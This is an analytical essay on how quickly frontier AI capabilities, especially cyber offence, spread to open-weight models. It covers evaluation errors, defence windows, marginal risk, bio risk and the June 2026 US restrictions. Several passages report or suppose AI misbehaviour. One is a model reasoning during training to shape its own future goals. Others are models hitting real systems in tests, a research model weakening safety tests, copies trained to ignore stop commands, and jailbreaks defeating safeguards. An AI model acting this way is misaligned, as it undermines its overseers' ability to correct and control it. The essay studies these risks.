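Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, has shown that a smaller evaluator can do this work and that the work can easily go wrong. On 2 October 2026, after comparing GLM-5.2 with two Claude models on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, the institute reported that advanced skill at building attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then repeated the test with GLM-5.3 and found more than twice the previous model's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

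At first GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that grades an attack, so any attack it had written earned no points. The institute suspected the test harness, the software that passes tasks and results to the model. It changed three settings that control how the harness requests the model's reasoning and feeds it back. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, and GLM-5.2 rose to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three at once, it could not tell which one mattered.

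Other evaluators have run ExploitBench on the same models. The table gives every result as a percentage of the maximum score:

| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | – |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 assessment | 21.4% | – | 38.1% |
| CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 test | 24% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | About 54% | – |
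| CAISI, best of three attempts | – | About 61% | – |

Identical weights can produce different scores. The Japanese result for GLM-5.3 was wrong by a factor of almost 14 until someone read the logs, and the error would have reassured the government. The error was easy to suspect because Z.ai and others had already reported that the model was good at the task being tested. An institute that is the first to test a model has no earlier results to compare with its own.

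With the revised settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of attack in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. In seven of the eight, it could run code of its choice. The institute cautions that it tested the browser's JavaScript engine alone, without the protections that surround it in a real browser. The weaknesses were also publicly known, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included solutions.

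The whole GLM-5.3 run took about 74 hours and cost an estimated $679 in usage fees. Making three attempts at each task, as CAISI did, would cost about $2,000. Almost any government could afford such a test, so it is probably harder to find staff who can tell a weak model from a faulty set-up.

Companies have more known weaknesses in their software than they can fix at once, so the institute also proposed that they use the results to give priority to those a downloadable model has exploited. The institute has not yet tested whether this improves companies' decisions.

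Other states' institutes seem to have done more with open-weight models jointly than alone. The international network of AI safety institutes chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its first joint test in November 2024. In 2025 Singapore led a second exercise with Japan, South Korea, Canada, the European Commission and others, testing Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The models' safeguards held better in some languages than in others. These results are useful to governments whose citizens don't write to chatbots in English, and American and Chinese developers have less reason than those governments to produce them. According to NIST, the network, since renamed, has also published key practices for measuring AI systems.

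### What carries over to the frontier

Of what evaluators learn from open-weight models, test methods carry over best to closed ones. A harness that loses a model's reasoning can spoil a test of a closed model too, and AISI's results with control vectors are a reason for caution for anyone who steers a closed model, including Anthropic. An institute that has practised on GLM-5.2 can also make better use of two weeks with an unreleased model.

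Safeguard research on open-weight models applies partly to closed ones. Methods for training a model to refuse requests or for filtering its training data could work for any developer. But developers of closed models also put filters around them and can ban users' accounts, and evaluators can't learn how well those measures work by testing weights alone.

Propensities, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice, are the least safe findings to generalise from one model to another. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 are both Chinese open-weight models, but R1-0528 was hijacked far more often than American models, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack. Neither result would help anyone predict how the next Claude model will behave.

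A model that understands how reinforcement learning works could choose its answers during training to influence what it becomes. In October 2026, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons this way without prompting. It apparently does so to protect goals it thinks its developers want, but Apollo warns that a model could protect bad goals by the same reasoning. Open weights suit this kind of research because researchers can read all of the model's written reasoning.

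OpenAI has seen related behaviour in its own models, some of which, late in reinforcement learning, reasoned so elaborately about tests and training that OpenAI found it hard to say whether they believed they were in a test. Both findings suggest that the behaviour isn't unique to GLM-5.3 and that evaluators should look for it in other models. They don't show how common it is in any particular closed model. In some cases the resemblance may have a simpler cause, since Anthropic alleges that Zhipu trained on Claude's answers, and a model trained on another model's answers can pick up its habits.

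Evaluators who rely on downloads also learn of new dangers late. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An institute that could test only downloaded models would have had to wait more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April before it could study that kind of ability. Japan's institute published its result on 30 October, after someone used GLM-5.3 against South Korean banks.

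## Whether catastrophic risk stays at the frontier or spreads

In 2026, the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack unaided appeared first in a frontier model and reached a downloadable one less than four months later. Other dangers may spread differently, or exist only while one developer is far ahead. Four mechanisms account for most of the concern about catastrophe:

| Mechanism | Who could cause it | Could a downloaded model, some months behind, be enough? |
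| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | Criminals, terrorists or states | Yes, against systems with unrepaired weaknesses |
| Biological weapons | A state, or a group with some laboratory skill | Yes, if the model supplies the help they lack |
| Loss of control over a model | A developer, or anyone who runs a capable model | Possibly, but stronger models would probably get there first |
| Seizure of power | A company, government or faction with a large lead | Rarely against rivals with better models, more easily against a country's own citizens |

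### Wider access and a moving frontier

The progress that lets a small developer copy an old capability also lets a large one reach a new capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. If a developer spends i dollars on computing power for training, the performance of the resulting AI model is

**p = f_a(f_h(i))**

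Here f_h gives the number of arithmetic operations that the money buys, and f_a gives the performance that a developer can get from that many operations. Both rise over time, because chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. This has two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
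- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys a better model each year, so the developers who spend the most keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train today. Better algorithms have halved the computing needed to reach a given capability about every eight months, and the computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If both trends continue, the training cost will halve about every six months (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6). A developer with $100 million could train such a model after about 20 months, and one with $1 million after about 60.

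Published weights remove most of the second wait. If the $100 million developer releases its model, anyone with the hardware to run it has the capability at month 20, whereas the smallest developer could not have trained it until month 60. In practice, followers need only a few months, since they also copy methods and distil existing models.

Leading developers extend their advantage by spending more and keeping their methods secret, but they lose it on tasks with a performance ceiling, where a better model is no more useful. Some harmful tasks probably have such a ceiling. For example, an attacker who wants to get into a server with a well-known, unpatched weakness gains little from a model that could also break into a bank. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, but perhaps only for a time.

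### The defence window

Suppose that a frontier model crosses a danger threshold at month 0 and an open-weight model crosses it at month L. Defenders get access to the frontier model at month a. They then need r months to find the weaknesses that it could exploit, repair them and get the repairs installed. They finish in time if

**a + r ≤ L**

AISI calls the period before month L "preparation time". The danger doesn't pass after month L, because nobody can recall the weights.

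A developer can lengthen the window by giving defenders a model before it goes on general sale. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations on the day it announced the model. Followers cannot distil a model until they can query it, so their lag, L, may grow while the defenders' wait for access, a, stays near zero. Keeping a model entirely in-house delays defenders as well as followers, so it does not lengthen the window.

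Defenders never repair everything at once. If they repair half of the remaining weaknesses every τ months, the share left when the open-weight model arrives is 2^(−(L − a)/τ). With immediate access and invented repair speeds:

| Time to repair half | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month (a browser that updates itself) | 6% | 1% |
| 12 months (old hospital equipment) | 79% | 67% |

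Delaying an open release by three months would protect another 12% of the hospital equipment but leave two-thirds of it exposed. Sectors that make repairs slowly would benefit more from speeding them up than from a slightly longer delay.

### Testing the window on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's smaller simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI has measured open-weight models as four to seven months behind the frontier, which implies that one should complete the same network between 7 August and 7 November.

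Kimi K3 did so slightly earlier. UK AISI and CAISI reported one complete attack in ten attempts, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement and 11 days before the predicted period began.

But K3 succeeded only once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would do no better than that about 15% of the time, so we cannot conclude from the test that K3 was worse than the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first. The Decoder reported that a later version, which Anthropic's partners received, completed the attack in six of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 60% would succeed at most once in ten attempts only about 0.2% of the time, so K3 had almost certainly not matched the version that defenders were using.

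The lag is longer when measured by average progress. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was released 172 days before K3's weights.

An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable model. At a 10% success rate, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, if nobody notices the early failures.

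GLM-5.3, released in August, offers a second test. A published security fix reveals where the weakness was, and users stay exposed until they install the update. Turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them by itself. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The two experiments' success rates can't be compared, but the results show that the ability had spread. They also show that publishing repairs during the window can help attackers unless users get the updates quickly.

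This window was shorter than Mythos Preview's lead had suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. At their earlier pace, open-weight developers would have needed perhaps 11 to 14 months to match it. Instead, KrASIA reported that Zhipu more than doubled its ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. Zhipu attributed the gains to more reinforcement learning. Another developer could train already public weights further in the same way, so tests on the day of release cannot establish the limit of what a model will later be able to do.

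### The next threshold

By December the frontier had moved much further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

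The models had some help in those runs, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, a downloadable model will solve Zero Energy between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report. It could happen sooner, because the capability is older than the report. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level of cyber danger. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

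Open-weight models could also take longer to catch up. AISI warned in July that its lag figures do not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the newest jumps in capability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 kept track of long attacks much better than GLM-5.2 but solved none of the tasks in the firm's hardest set.

### What defenders did with the time

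Anthropic reported that in two weeks Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 weaknesses in Mozilla's Firefox browser, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. After getting early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Other companies show a similar surge. Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Extra spending explains some of the rise, since Anthropic's programme for defenders offered up to $100 million in credits. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools the project already used.

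Defenders can find weaknesses faster and still lose to attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more for now. Automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten, but a hospital cannot accept one that occasionally shuts down its network.

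Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both can be right, since Hugging Face has specialists who could start using a downloaded model within hours and most hospitals do not.

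### Misuse so far and the argument from marginal risk

By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help with attacks, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

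That quotation also applies to closed models, because illegal resellers sell access to them. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

People who favour open release often respond with an argument from marginal risk. They say that the harm people do with a model is the wrong measure, because some of it would have happened anyway. The right measure is

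**marginal risk = (p₁ − p₀) × H**

where p₁ is an attacker's chance of success with the newly released model, p₀ is the chance with whatever is already available, and H is the harm from a successful attack. If a search engine, a jailbroken closed model or last year's open model would have served as well, p₁ and p₀ are nearly equal and the release adds little risk.

The NCSC's account partly supports this argument. None of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting was new, and the agency wrote that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. There is also evidence about p₀ from before Mythos Preview. The start-up AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's skill. The safeguards on closed models can also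 be bypassed. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One reply is that familiar attacks can become more dangerous. The NCSC also describes the tools as "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. If an attacker could once try only ten companies and can now try ten thousand, the total harm rises even if the chance of success at each stays the same. The formula above leaves this out unless it also multiplies by the number of attempts.

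Another reply is that comparing each release only with its predecessor misses the accumulated risk. Suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time and each of six successive releases adds 5 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to the last one, and a regulator using that baseline would approve all six, but the attacker would then succeed 40% of the time.

Closed models are also a weak baseline because their developers can change them. A company that learns of a jailbreak can block it and ban the accounts that used it, so p₀ may fall over time. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, p₁ stays the same or rises with further training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that open models "potentially present a higher risk" but that all powerful models should face safety tests, a position that does not require knowing how much riskier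 open models are.

The evidence from 2026 so far slightly favours the marginal-risk argument for ordinary crime. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that in early November experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses. The NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks is compatible with this if criminals used AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The AI tools are also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. None of these attacks came close to collapsing a critical system, so they are weak evidence for or against catastrophic risk.

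### Biological weapons

A software company can repair a weakness in days and send the repair to millions of machines, but there is no comparable way to protect the human body. In the defence window, r could be years for a vaccine or a cure, while L is only months. Pilz and colleagues suggest that where technology favours attack, even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone had designed with a somewhat weaker one.

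Early warning is therefore less useful than in cyber, unless governments use it for measures that work against many diseases, such as better detection and protective equipment. Decisions made before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, matter more. In experiments, leaving it out protected a model for longer than safeguards added afterwards.

There is little direct evidence on current open-weight models. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on dual-use biology (research that could serve medicine or weapons). These results don't show whether GLM-5.2 would let someone do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

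Sceptics can reasonably argue that the marginal risk is still small, because making and spreading a pathogen requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and much of the relevant knowledge is already in libraries. But a model can also answer questions about why an experiment failed, which a library cannot, and removing its refusals takes few resources. The absence of attacks is poor evidence that the risk is small, because even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 1%, ten years without one would still be about 90% likely.

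Some of the danger may come from models that were never at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biological models can need very little computing power. An early version of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of the level at which the EU begins to treat a model as general-purpose. That training run would cost about $110 at the rental price and efficiency assumed in earlier sections. AlphaFold is a scientific tool, but a dangerous biological model might be as cheap to train, and oversight of the largest developers could miss it.

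### Loss of control

Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. This danger is likely to appear first inside a frontier company, because a model must be capable enough to get around its supervisors, and the companies that develop the most capable models have them before anyone else can use them. OpenAI's August statement about Astra, for example, described a possible danger that the company had found in a model outsiders could not yet buy or download.

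Companies also give their own models access that an ordinary customer's copy doesn't have. A model that automates AI research may write training code, run experiments and judge their results. If its goals were bad, it could use that access to weaken safety tests or influence the training of its successor.

Automated research could also widen the gap between the frontier and open-weight models. If it made progress five times as fast, a four-month lag would cover as much progress as 20 months do today. Pilz and colleagues describe how automated research might favour the leaders, who could run more and better automated researchers than their followers. A company could then pass through a dangerous stage before any open-weight model came near it, and testing downloaded models would give no warning.

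The incidents of 2026 mostly fit this picture. During security tests that summer, models built by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic got into real systems, as Martin reported in September. Most used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed passwords. Their developers had told them to hack something, so the incidents were failures of containment rather than rebellions. But they happened at well-funded companies running deliberate tests.

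One reason to worry about later copies is that they can run without supervision. OpenAI monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does in internal use, including its written reasoning, and requires it to pass an alignment evaluation before that use begins. But someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can give it a bank account and a goal, and let it run unwatched. They can also train it to ignore instructions to stop.

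A closed model that tried to escape would have to copy its own weights out of a guarded data centre. An open-weight model's files are already public, so a copy would need only money and hardware to run. K3 needs at least 12 large accelerators, which limits where a copy could run undetected. But Zhipu has released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at 4 bits each, those parameters take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on two accelerators.

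Numbers matter as well. If n people run a model and each has an independent chance q of losing control of it in a year, the chance that at least one does is

**1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If q is one in 10,000 and n is 10,000 (both invented numbers), the result is 63%. The real chances are not independent, because every unmodified copy has the same flaws. If the weights contain a tendency to resist shutdown, it could appear in thousands of places at once. If they don't, the total risk could be close to zero.

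The first catastrophic loss of control is more likely at the frontier, because an escaped copy of an older model would face defenders with stronger models and cloud companies that could cut off its hardware. Later copies add to the danger mainly if frontier developers get through a dangerous stage safely by supervising their models, and someone then publishes equally capable weights that people run without that supervision.

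### Seizure of power

A company, a government or a faction within one could use AI to take power that nobody has granted it. Of the four mechanisms, this one depends most on having better AI than others. Pilz and colleagues note that a small advantage can bring very large gains in direct contests such as trading and litigation, and the same could be true of armed forces or intelligence services. A group would find it much harder to overpower others if their models were as good as its own.

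Open-weight models are a partial check on the leading developer's power. If rivals can download a model four months behind the leader's best, the leader has little time to exploit its advantage. The check weakens if automated research lets the leader make years' worth of progress in those four months. It is also incomplete because the leader's advantage includes computing power as well as weights. A group with 100,000 accelerators can run 100 times as many copies of a model as a rival with 1,000, even if both use identical weights.

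Within a single country, open release can have the opposite effect. People who try to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. A government that replaced enough of them with AI would depend less on their cooperation. It would not need the world's best model for surveillance, censorship and routine administration, because its opponents would be its own citizens. This argument is based on how power works, not yet on any documented case. A closed developer that discovered such a use could suspend the account, but no developer can remove downloaded weights from a ministry's own servers.

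## Whether the frontier stays beyond other states' reach

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models and lifted the ban 18 days later. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, called the ban the first time Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" on American AI abroad.

### The restrictions of June 2026

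Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Americans lost access to both models too, because Anthropic could not check nationalities quickly enough. Older Claude models stayed available.

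The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, so most of what outsiders know about its reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the finding minor and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The order also relied on a new reading of export-control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had stretched the law to cover the mere use of a model.

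OpenAI held back its newest model, GPT-5.6, in the same month. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment write that the government barred its public release. But OpenAI described this as a request, under which it first gave access to a small group of partners after telling the government who was taking part. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure.

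| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 17 June | G7 leaders discuss access with AI executives in Evian, France |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for selected American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
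| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to customers worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

Fortune (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June allowed Mythos 5 only for "certain trusted partners" and left Fable 5 blocked. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported the full reversal four days later. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI also waited for the administration's approval before its general release.

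By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

### What allies could do about it

Less than two weeks before the order, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Britain had done more than most to earn an exemption, because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. Euronews (2026) reported that the European Commission objected that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

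At the G7 summit, President Macron warned that France would not buy American models if "overnight, you can just flip the switch". He also sought to regain access, and Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes his talks about supplying the best models through trusted partners. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that rivals as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France called for European AI.

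Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, was more doubtful about an all-out race. She told Nolan that closing a gap of only a few percentage points may not be worth the cost, and that Europe should focus on smaller, more efficient models.

Open-weight models already had the capability that had alarmed the US government. When Anthropic repeated the tests in Amazon's report, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The order therefore denied foreigners a capability they could already get by downloading an open-weight model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the report and the weights could check it.

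This does not make Kimi K2.7 a substitute for the withdrawn models. The Amazon technique had not unlocked Mythos 5's best hacking skills, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model released during the cut-off, was about four months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. More than 170 technology executives complained in an open letter that the order deprived defenders of their strongest tools. For ordinary work, customers could still buy GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models, which were closer replacements than any open model. Little public evidence shows how many customers switched to open weights. An 18-day restriction on one company's newest products was a mild test, and a longer one covering every American developer would reveal much more.

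### Carnegie's four worlds

Winter-Levy and colleagues advise middle powers to plan around two variables: how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. The two give four possible worlds. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium, and the names of the others suggest this arrangement:

| | Small premium | Large premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
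| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies extend their lead because huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains and distillation no longer works. Washington then has the means and the motive to ration the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a position in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

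The variables suggest a policy for each of the other three worlds. In Adopt for Advantage, a state can download most of what it needs and has time to use it, so it should spend on engineers, data and public services. In Transform or Die, it has the same cheap models but little time, so slow institutions are a bigger problem than access. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think most institutions, including governments, already can't keep up. In Tiered Access, a state should bargain for a place in the upper tier, at least for its cyber agency, and use open models for other work.

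Because governments have to choose before they know which future they will face, Winter-Levy and colleagues favour measures that work in several. They favour leverage at supply-chain chokepoints above all, which they consider useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. Where the choice is unclear, they recommend keeping options open and gathering information. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects a related plan of Leicht's, to tie Europe's industry to American frontier companies in return for access, as a recipe for further capture. Her objection has some force, because a factory that can run only on one company's model gives that company leverage too. The plan therefore works only if the factory is harder to replace than the model.

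By late 2026, progress was clearly fast. The premium varied by task and, in cyber, from month to month. The cyber premium was large in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and smaller by September, after Zhipu had released GLM-5.3. It was large again in December, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models could break into a hardened test network that no open-weight model had been shown to defeat. So office work resembles the Transform or Die world, while cyber moves between that world and Chokepoint World with each major release.

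Transform or Die may be unstable, because a steady four-month lag means a growing premium when progress speeds up. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that heavy spending on computing power could produce both fast progress and a large lead.

### When a few months could be decisive

Leicht makes two good arguments that the frontier could be decisive despite the evidence that followers stay close. A short lead could become permanent if AI speeds up AI research, and it could be enough to win a conflict if attackers have better models than defenders.

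Take research first. Suppose a leader and a follower take the same path, four months apart, and capability doubles every 12 months. The leader's model is always 26% better (2^(4/12) = 1.26), which is useful but not decisive. Now suppose that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, because better models do more of the research. If the first takes 12 months, the leader's capability after t months is

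**C(t) = 24 / (24 − t)**

and the follower's is the same formula with t − 4 in place of t:

| Months elapsed | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 times |
| 21 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.3 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 4.4 | 3.7 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 5.1 | 6.3 times |

The follower has not slowed down at all. Its four months simply cost more as the leader accelerates. (The formula reaches infinity at month 24, so something must break the pattern before then.)

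The argument depends on three assumptions. Each improvement must make the next one come sooner, despite limits on chips and on how quickly experiments run. The leader must keep its new methods private, or followers will jump ahead by copying them. The leader must also turn better models into economic or military power before the others catch up.

RAND, an American research institute, has modelled the conditions in which one bloc's lead becomes irreversible. The model compares blocs by the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. A lead can become irreversible when the leading AI speeds up its own progress, and in other cases through widespread deployment. This supports the view that use matters, although a country that deploys AI on rented foreign servers accumulates little hardware of its own.

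The best answer to this argument is that physical production takes time. Leicht himself gave an example in his June interview: if an American company discovers a new material a few months before a European one, and either needs 24 months to start production, the lead hardly matters. He added that it would matter if factories also sped up, or if the leader patented everything first. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, cautions that superintelligence is not certain and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. The argument therefore describes a real possibility that nobody has yet demonstrated. It is still a problem for governments that treat open models as insurance, because that insurance would fail when they needed it most.

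The security argument is less speculative. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects attackers to get near-leading models through theft, jailbreaks or open release, and thinks attack and defence may be so closely balanced that a small advantage decides the outcome. If so, a defender with a somewhat weaker model loses. That conclusion assumes that the model matters more than preparation, and that nobody with a better model helps the defender.

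Both assumptions look doubtful when the attackers are criminals. Whoever attacked South Korea's banks that autumn used models that the banks could also have obtained. Frontier companies' discoveries also reach countries without access to their models. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox, every user who installed the update benefited. But frontier companies will not repair a ministry's custom-built tax software, and a hostile state with its own frontier developer can attack with models that its victim cannot download. Leicht's argument is already strong in these cases, even if research does not accelerate.

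### What followers do to the leaders' revenue

Cheap followers shorten the time in which a leader can charge for being the only supplier. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month while nothing matches it and half that afterwards, and customers use it for a year:

| Followers catch up after | Revenue over the year |
| --- | --- |
| 4 months | $8 billion |
| 8 months | $10 billion |
| Never | $12 billion |

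Leicht made the same point on the 80,000 Hours podcast about why Washington would dislike openly released models that trail the leading models by four months. Trillion-dollar companies would have only four months to sell an exclusive product, and defenders would know that every terrorist would soon have whatever the leaders had built.

Fast followers could slow the frontier by taking revenue that leaders would otherwise spend on their next training run. They could also speed it up, since a leader can escape cheap competition only by releasing something better. A slowdown is hard to see so far. In June, DW put Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $47 billion and its valuation at almost a trillion dollars. There are signs of pressure on price. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the model used tokens more efficiently and that every company was now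 thinking about spending. But this pressure may not come only from followers, since American rivals also compete on price.

How much of its lead a developer loses by testing longer before release depends on how followers catch up. If they mostly distil released models, they can't start until release, so the leader can test for an extra month without losing much of its exclusive period. Independent followers keep working during the tests, so the extra month cuts the leader's exclusive period from four months to three.

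### A 60 to 90 day wait against a four-month lag

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One part would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and research could continue with older models in the meantime.

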